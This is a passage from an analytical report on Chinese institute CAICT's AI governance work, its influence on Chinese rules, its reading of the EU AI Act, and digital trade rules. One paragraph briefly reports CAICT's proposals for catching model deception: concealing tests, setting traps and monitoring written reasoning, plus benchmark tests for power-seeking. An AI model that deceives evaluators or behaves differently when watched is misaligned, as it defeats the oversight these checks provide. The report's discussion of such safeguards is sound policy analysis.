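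The reports' recommendations have changed more than the risks they list. The 2023 report was mostly about what regulators should do, whereas the 2026 report gives companies a framework that CAICT calls "two horizontals and three verticals" (两横三纵). The horizontals are management and technology, and the verticals are development, deployment and use. Under the framework, developers clean their data and have testers attack the model, while deployers secure the servers and filter harmful requests. Once people are using the model, the company controls access, watermarks the output and watches for signs of emotional dependence.

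CAICT suggests addressing deception by hiding from the model whether it is being tested, setting traps, and monitoring its written reasoning. These methods address the problem more directly than a one-time filing would. But each company decides how much risk it will accept, and CAICT sets no common level of danger at which development must stop. A company under commercial pressure could follow every step and still accept too much risk.

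Outside testing could make up for this, and CAICT runs a safety benchmark with more than 30 organisations. CAICT says the 2025 version covers five areas, including advanced risks, but the published results have been narrower. ChinAI found that the first version, in April 2024, included tests for power-seeking and hostility to humanity, but that the update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only on hallucination, the tendency to state falsehoods. In the results that ChinAI reproduced, all fifteen models hallucinated more than 10% of the time. These results are useful to a company choosing a chatbot, but they provide little evidence about deception.

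### Did the institute influence the Interim Measures?

Evidence of influence has to predate July 2023, when seven agencies issued the final text. The CAC had published a draft on its own that April, and MIIT was among the agencies that joined it for the final version. The final text was more lenient than the draft. The draft required providers to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, while the final text requires them to take effective measures to improve its quality. It also exempts systems that are not offered to the public.

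These changes fit the institute's views, and MIIT's participation gave the academy an obvious way to offer advice. But AI companies also wanted looser rules, and nothing in the institute's reports links a named researcher to the drafting. CAICT explains the Interim Measures at length in the 2023 report but doesn't claim any part in them.

The phrase "agile governance" is also uncertain evidence of CAICT's influence. The general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council adopted it in their 2022 opinions on the ethics of science and technology, which the 2023 report cites, so the institute was developing an idea that was already official policy. When the State Council called for "dynamic and agile" AI governance in August 2025, it may have drawn on CAICT's work or just on its own earlier language.

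The evidence on labelling is also ambiguous. The 2023 report recommended a unified standard for identifying AI-generated content, and the government issued detailed labelling measures in 2025. The report may have influenced those measures, but China had regulated the labelling of synthetic media before the report came out, so officials could have issued them without it.

The academy's influence on voluntary rules is much better documented. CAICT drafted a set of AI safety commitments through the AIIA in December 2024 and reports that 22 companies have signed them. In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed 43 examples of what they were doing to comply. CAICT is also leading work on an industry standard for managing AI risks. This work can matter even without legal force, because contracts or regulations may later include such standards. However, the institute's share is unclear because the work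 is credited to the academy and the alliance.

### One AI law or many separate rules

China has mostly regulated AI piece by piece, with separate rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative services. Regulators can write such rules quickly and aim them at a known problem, but the rules leave gaps, such as the government's internal use of AI, and agencies' responsibilities overlap. A single statute could set common definitions, divide responsibility among the agencies and settle liability. However, it would take longer to pass and amend, a drawback for those who favor agile governance.

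In its 2023 report, CAICT called for progress on an AI Law covering industrial development, ethics and absolute prohibitions. It also asked for detailed rules for particular uses, informed by the sandbox trials. The two are compatible if the law defines institutions and basic duties while lower-level rules handle the technology. CAICT did not draft any articles, so it left open which duties belonged in the law.

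Scholars led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had made a more specific proposal in their model law of August 2023, which included a national AI office and a "negative list" of higher-risk AI. Anyone developing or providing a system on the list would first need a permit, while other systems would only require filing. The model law relies more on approval before release than the institute's report does, although further checks could follow a permit. CAICT thanks the academy's law institute for help with the January 2026 report, so the two groups have contact.

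The government appears less committed to a single AI law than it was. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI law, but the 2025 plan referred only to advancing legislation for the healthy development of AI. In its January 2026 survey of Chinese policy, CAICT describes existing rules for algorithms and generative AI, enforcement campaigns, a guide to safety standards, and drafts on AI ethics and on services that imitate human companions, but lists no comprehensive AI statute. The report's recommendations to industry do not repeat the institute's 2023 call for an AI Law.

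## How do the reports read the EU AI Act and international digital rules?

The European Union already has the kind of comprehensive AI law that the institute wanted for China in 2023. The institute discusses the EU AI Act in its 2023 report on large models and in a 2025 study of digital trade rules. It values the Act's influence and some of its tools but finds it strict, and its own idea of good regulation is closer to Britain's.

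### The Act and its 2026 amendment

The EU AI Act sets duties according to how much harm a system could do. It bans some uses outright, such as scoring people on their social behaviour and treating them unfairly as a result. High-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, need risk management, suitable data, human supervision and an assessment before sale. Disclosure duties apply to chatbots and deepfakes but not to most other software. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which developers can build into many products. Providers must document each model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses systemic risk, and its provider must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

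In June 2026 the EU amended the AI Act to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, because technical standards and national enforcement were not ready. Wang and Qu (2026), in *欧盟《人工智能法》合规与风险防控研究报告*, a compliance guide for Chinese companies, give the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as recruitment software and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duties for general-purpose models, in force since August 2025, were not postponed. The amendment also bans AI that produces child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The institute's 2023 and 2025 reports predate the amendment.

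### What the institute values, and what it finds too strict

The institute's fullest account of foreign AI law is in *大模型治理蓝皮报告（2023 年）*, a report on large models that CAICT and the Chinese Academy of Sciences published in November 2023. The report predicts that the EU AI Act will have a "Brussels effect", in which EU rules shape those of other countries. It cites Canada's decision to design its AI bill to fit the EU's, and the joint endorsement of a risk-based approach by the EU and the United States. Both examples show that governments accept the principle of matching duties to risk, but this falls well short of copying the Act.

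The institute describes the Act as harsh in general tone but sees elements of agile governance in it. It approves of the regulatory sandboxes because they lower the cost of compliance early in development and let officials guide companies as they work. It also highlights a provision for regular talks between the EU's AI Office and the developers of large models.

The institute's criticism is less specific. It does not estimate what compliance would cost or name a duty that the EU should drop. Its one concrete complaint is that the EU required AI-generated content to carry a label without explaining how, whereas China already had a detailed labelling guide. That comparison is a little unfair, since the EU law was still a draft.

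Several of the recommendations for China have European counterparts, including the sandboxes and the list of AI uses sorted by risk, though the institute does not name the EU as a model. It also wants accredited outside assessors whose qualifications officials would review each year. The main difference, and the closest the institute comes to telling China what to avoid, is that the EU put its list of high-risk categories in an annex to the law, while the institute would use standards and lower-level documents that officials can change after each trial.

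The academy's Internet Law Research Center admires the Act more openly. In the foreword to CAICT's *互联网法治研究报告(2025 年)* (2025), it calls the Act benchmark legislation and says that pairing a general law with detailed implementing rules is an emerging pattern.

### Checking the description against the law

The 2023 report describes the draft that the European Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023. Negotiators later changed that draft, so a Chinese company that relied on the report today would get several things wrong about the Act.

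| Subject | The 2023 report | The Act as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Highest fine | €40 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | €35 million or 7% |
| Inferring people's emotions | Banned in policing, border control, workplaces and education | Banned in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| General-purpose models | Every provider registers its model in an EU database | Providers notify the European Commission if a model reaches the computing threshold |
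| AI Office | A new body with its own management board | Part of the European Commission |

Two other mistakes are unrelated to the date. The report's table of banned uses presents crime prediction, the mass collection of face images and emotion inference as three purposes for which nobody may use live facial recognition, but the Act bans each of them separately. A company that collected faces from the internet to build a database would break the law even if it never used live facial recognition.

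The institute also writes that independent bodies assess high-risk systems. Wang and Qu explain that providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own systems. The Act requires outside assessment mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already needed it under other EU laws. The institute therefore makes the Act look more burdensome than it is, which weakens its judgement that the law is harsh.

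The institute correctly noticed the most important change for large models, which was that Parliament had taken them off the high-risk list and given them their own rules, after lobbying by Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. The final law kept them separate. In Ding Xiaodong's Chinese translation of the Act (2024), Article 1 lists the rules for general-purpose models apart from those for high-risk systems.

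### The United States and Britain

In 2023 the institute thought American AI policy was moving from scattered measures towards a system. At least 25 states had considered AI bills that year, and senators had proposed a federal licensing scheme. Its main evidence was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers of the riskiest models to notify the government during training and share their safety test results. The institute called this America's first binding filing system, using the same word (备案) it uses for China's algorithm filing. The two are only loosely similar, because the American rule concerned dangerous capabilities, while China's applies to services that can influence public opinion.

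President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the trend did not last. In its 2025 trade study, the institute says the American government uses tariffs and bilateral deals to open markets for US technology companies.

The institute places Britain between a "hard-line" EU and a less interventionist United States. Britain's 2023 white paper left AI to existing regulators, such as those for finance and medicines, and gave them shared principles instead of a new law. Ministers would start with guidance, watch the results and revise the approach. This is close to the agile governance that the institute recommends for China. One weakness the institute reports in the British plan is that a general-purpose model has so many uses that no single regulator is responsible for it. Britain's answer was central coordination, but the institute gives no example of this working.

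### The white papers on global digital governance

CAICT published a white paper on global digital governance every year from 2020 to 2023. The cover of the fourth, *全球数字治理白皮书（2023 年）* (2023), names only the academy. CAICT defines global digital governance as the process by which the parties involved agree on norms, rules, standards, procedures and means of enforcement to solve worldwide digital problems. The aim is for each party to know what behaviour to expect from the others. The parties include companies and experts as well as governments. By CAICT's count, companies and experts take part in 16 of 24 United Nations digital bodies and forums.

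CAICT shares the institute's concern about AI's false answers and unpredictable abilities. It also warns that models become easier to misuse as they grow more powerful, and that armies may use them in autonomous weapons. Over the long term, machines could replace human invention and judgement as well as labour. CAICT worries most about how quickly AI spreads, because general-purpose models were widely used within about five years of first appearing, which left governments little time to prepare.

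It does not rank these dangers or judge how severe they are. On cybersecurity, for example, it cites research by the security company Check Point that criminals were using OpenAI's tools to write malicious code, and IBM's finding that organisations using AI and automation widely dealt with data breaches 108 days faster. Both findings can be true, but a regulator would need to know which effect is larger.

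The white paper sorts governments by how they regulate:

- The EU applies one law across all industries and sorts systems by risk.
- The United States relies mainly on guidance and standards, with stricter demands on the most powerful models.
- Britain gives common principles to separate regulators.
- China writes short, targeted rules quickly and adds technical standards.
- Singapore offers voluntary tests against 11 principles.
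- India had recently moved from leaving AI alone towards regulating it.

These descriptions are useful as an introduction, but CAICT does not compare results, so they cannot show which approach prevents more harm.

### The warning about parallel systems

CAICT also warns that the United States and China may be building separate digital systems. China's share of American imports of ICT products fell from 53% in 2018 to 41% in 2022. Over the same period, Mexico's share rose from 16% to 23% and Vietnam's from 3% to 9%. The American share of China's ICT exports fell from 21% to 18%. CAICT fears that fewer business ties will reduce contact between people, making it harder to agree on rules.

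CAICT's own figures on services don't show China and the United States separating. Trade in ICT services between the two countries kept growing from 2018 to 2021, and the United States remained the second-largest market for China's exports of them. The goods figures may also exaggerate the separation, because a laptop assembled in Vietnam can contain many Chinese parts. Fully parallel systems would need incompatible standards, networks or laws, which CAICT does not measure. The evidence roughly supports CAICT's more limited claim that there are first signs of such systems.

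The white paper ends with forecasts instead of proposals for China. CAICT expected developing countries to cooperate more closely and the United Nations to gain importance through its Global Digital Compact. It also expected talks on AI to begin with weapons and false information, partly because more than 70 countries and regions would hold elections in 2024. CAICT clearly favors the United Nations and a larger role for developing countries.

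### How the institute counts digital trade agreements

The institute's most detailed work on international rules is CAICT's *全球数字经贸规则年度观察报告（2025 年）* (September 2025), whose cover names the institute. It counts 138 free trade agreements with digital provisions, about 37% of all those in existence, covering more than 110 countries. The provisions range from accepting electronic signatures to banning customs duties on downloads.

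The study does not explain how the institute arrived at 138. The percentage implies a total of about 373 agreements, roughly the number the World Trade Organization (WTO) lists as in force. The institute may therefore have left out signed agreements that are not yet in force.

Using TAPED, an academic database of digital trade provisions, the institute also counts agreements with cooperative rules, such as promises to share experience or work on common standards. It finds 109 between different regions, 33 within Asia, 27 within the Americas, 13 within Europe and one within Africa. These total 183, more than the 138 agreements said to have any digital provisions at all. The institute does not address the difference, but the larger figure may include agreements that are not free trade agreements, such as the EU's digital partnerships with Japan and South Korea.

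### Are the rules becoming softer?

The institute's main finding is that cooperative and non-binding rules are becoming more common. Until 2018, cooperation mostly meant exchanging customs documents or helping small firms sell online. Newer agreements cover AI, semiconductors and 6G. In the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA), which Singapore, Chile and New Zealand signed in 2020, more than half of the digital economy rules are cooperative. Of the 13 core digital topics the institute examined, only customs duties on electronic transmissions and market access for ICT services had purely binding rules.

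The evidence for growth is incomplete. Because countries are signing more digital agreements, the number with cooperative rules would rise even if the mix of binding and cooperative rules stayed the same. The figures for the 13 topics show that mix but not how it has changed. A better test would compare the binding share of each year's new agreements.

AI rules are the clearest example of soft rules. The institute finds them in 17 agreements, mostly as promises to try to follow principles such as transparency and fairness. Nobody reviews whether governments comply, and a breach cannot go to dispute settlement. The institute considers this an advantage, because countries with different laws can agree on something now and strengthen it later. Poorer countries can also join without rewriting their laws. The drawback is that a company harmed by a breach has no remedy.

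Binding trade rules can also protect national AI laws. The EU and Japan agreed not to require prior permission for data transfers, but a footnote allows either side to require certification of commercial AI services. According to the institute, this lets the EU apply the AI Act's checks to a foreign high-risk system without breaking the agreement on data transfers.

The study's ranking of countries by influence over trade rules is less reliable. The institute says it chose 15 members of two Asia-Pacific trade agreements, the CPTPP and RCEP, but the ranking includes the United States and India, which belong to neither. The institute says China has signed an average number of digital agreements and has considerable potential.

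### Moving data across borders

Binding rules differ most on data. The United States wrote free data flows into its agreements with Mexico, Canada and Japan. The EU allows personal data to leave if the destination protects it well enough or the exporter adds safeguards. China and India keep the right to require companies to store data within their borders. In its 2023 white paper, CAICT reports that the United States stopped defending free data flows at the WTO that October to give Congress room to regulate large technology companies.

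China's own rules on data exports cover two kinds of data, personal information and "important data". The Internet Law Research Center describes three legal routes for exporting them: a government security assessment, a standard contract or certification. Free trade zones can also publish lists of the data that need these procedures, and data not on a zone's list can be exported without them. Shanghai, Hainan and several other places published such lists in 2025.

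The institute argues for open data flows on economic grounds, citing an OECD estimate that open flows with safeguards would raise world GDP by 1.77%, while a complete ban would reduce it by 4.5%. It also reports that more than 30 countries require some data to stay within their borders, and names India, Turkey and Kenya as having many such measures. That passage does not mention China, although the institute acknowledges elsewhere that China keeps the option of imposing such requirements.

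### Compared with China's official position

China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It calls for equal rights to develop AI, risk-based testing and agile governance. It also supports discussion of an international AI body under the United Nations, and opposes exclusive blocs and the use of technological monopolies or unilateral measures to hold other countries back.

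The institute's large-model report, published a month later, repeats much of this but makes more practical proposals for testing. It argues that the international standards bodies work too slowly for AI safety, and proposes that experts from many countries develop test methods together, with richer countries providing money and training to poorer ones. It adds that the tests should respect each country's culture and "political security". Under that condition, governments could probably agree on a test of whether a model helps people make weapons, but it would be much harder to agree on a test of how a chatbot discusses political leaders.

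In its 2023 white paper, CAICT says less about American technology restrictions than the Chinese government does. It blames the fall in trade on "various" economic policies and does not name the American controls on advanced chips.

The trade study gives the least detail on what China itself would have to change. China has applied to join both DEPA and the CPTPP, and the institute reports that the DEPA talks have progressed and that China is testing new rules in free trade zones. The CPTPP restricts governments from forcing companies to store data locally or hand over source code, though it allows exceptions. The institute explains these terms clearly but does not identify which Chinese laws conflict with them.
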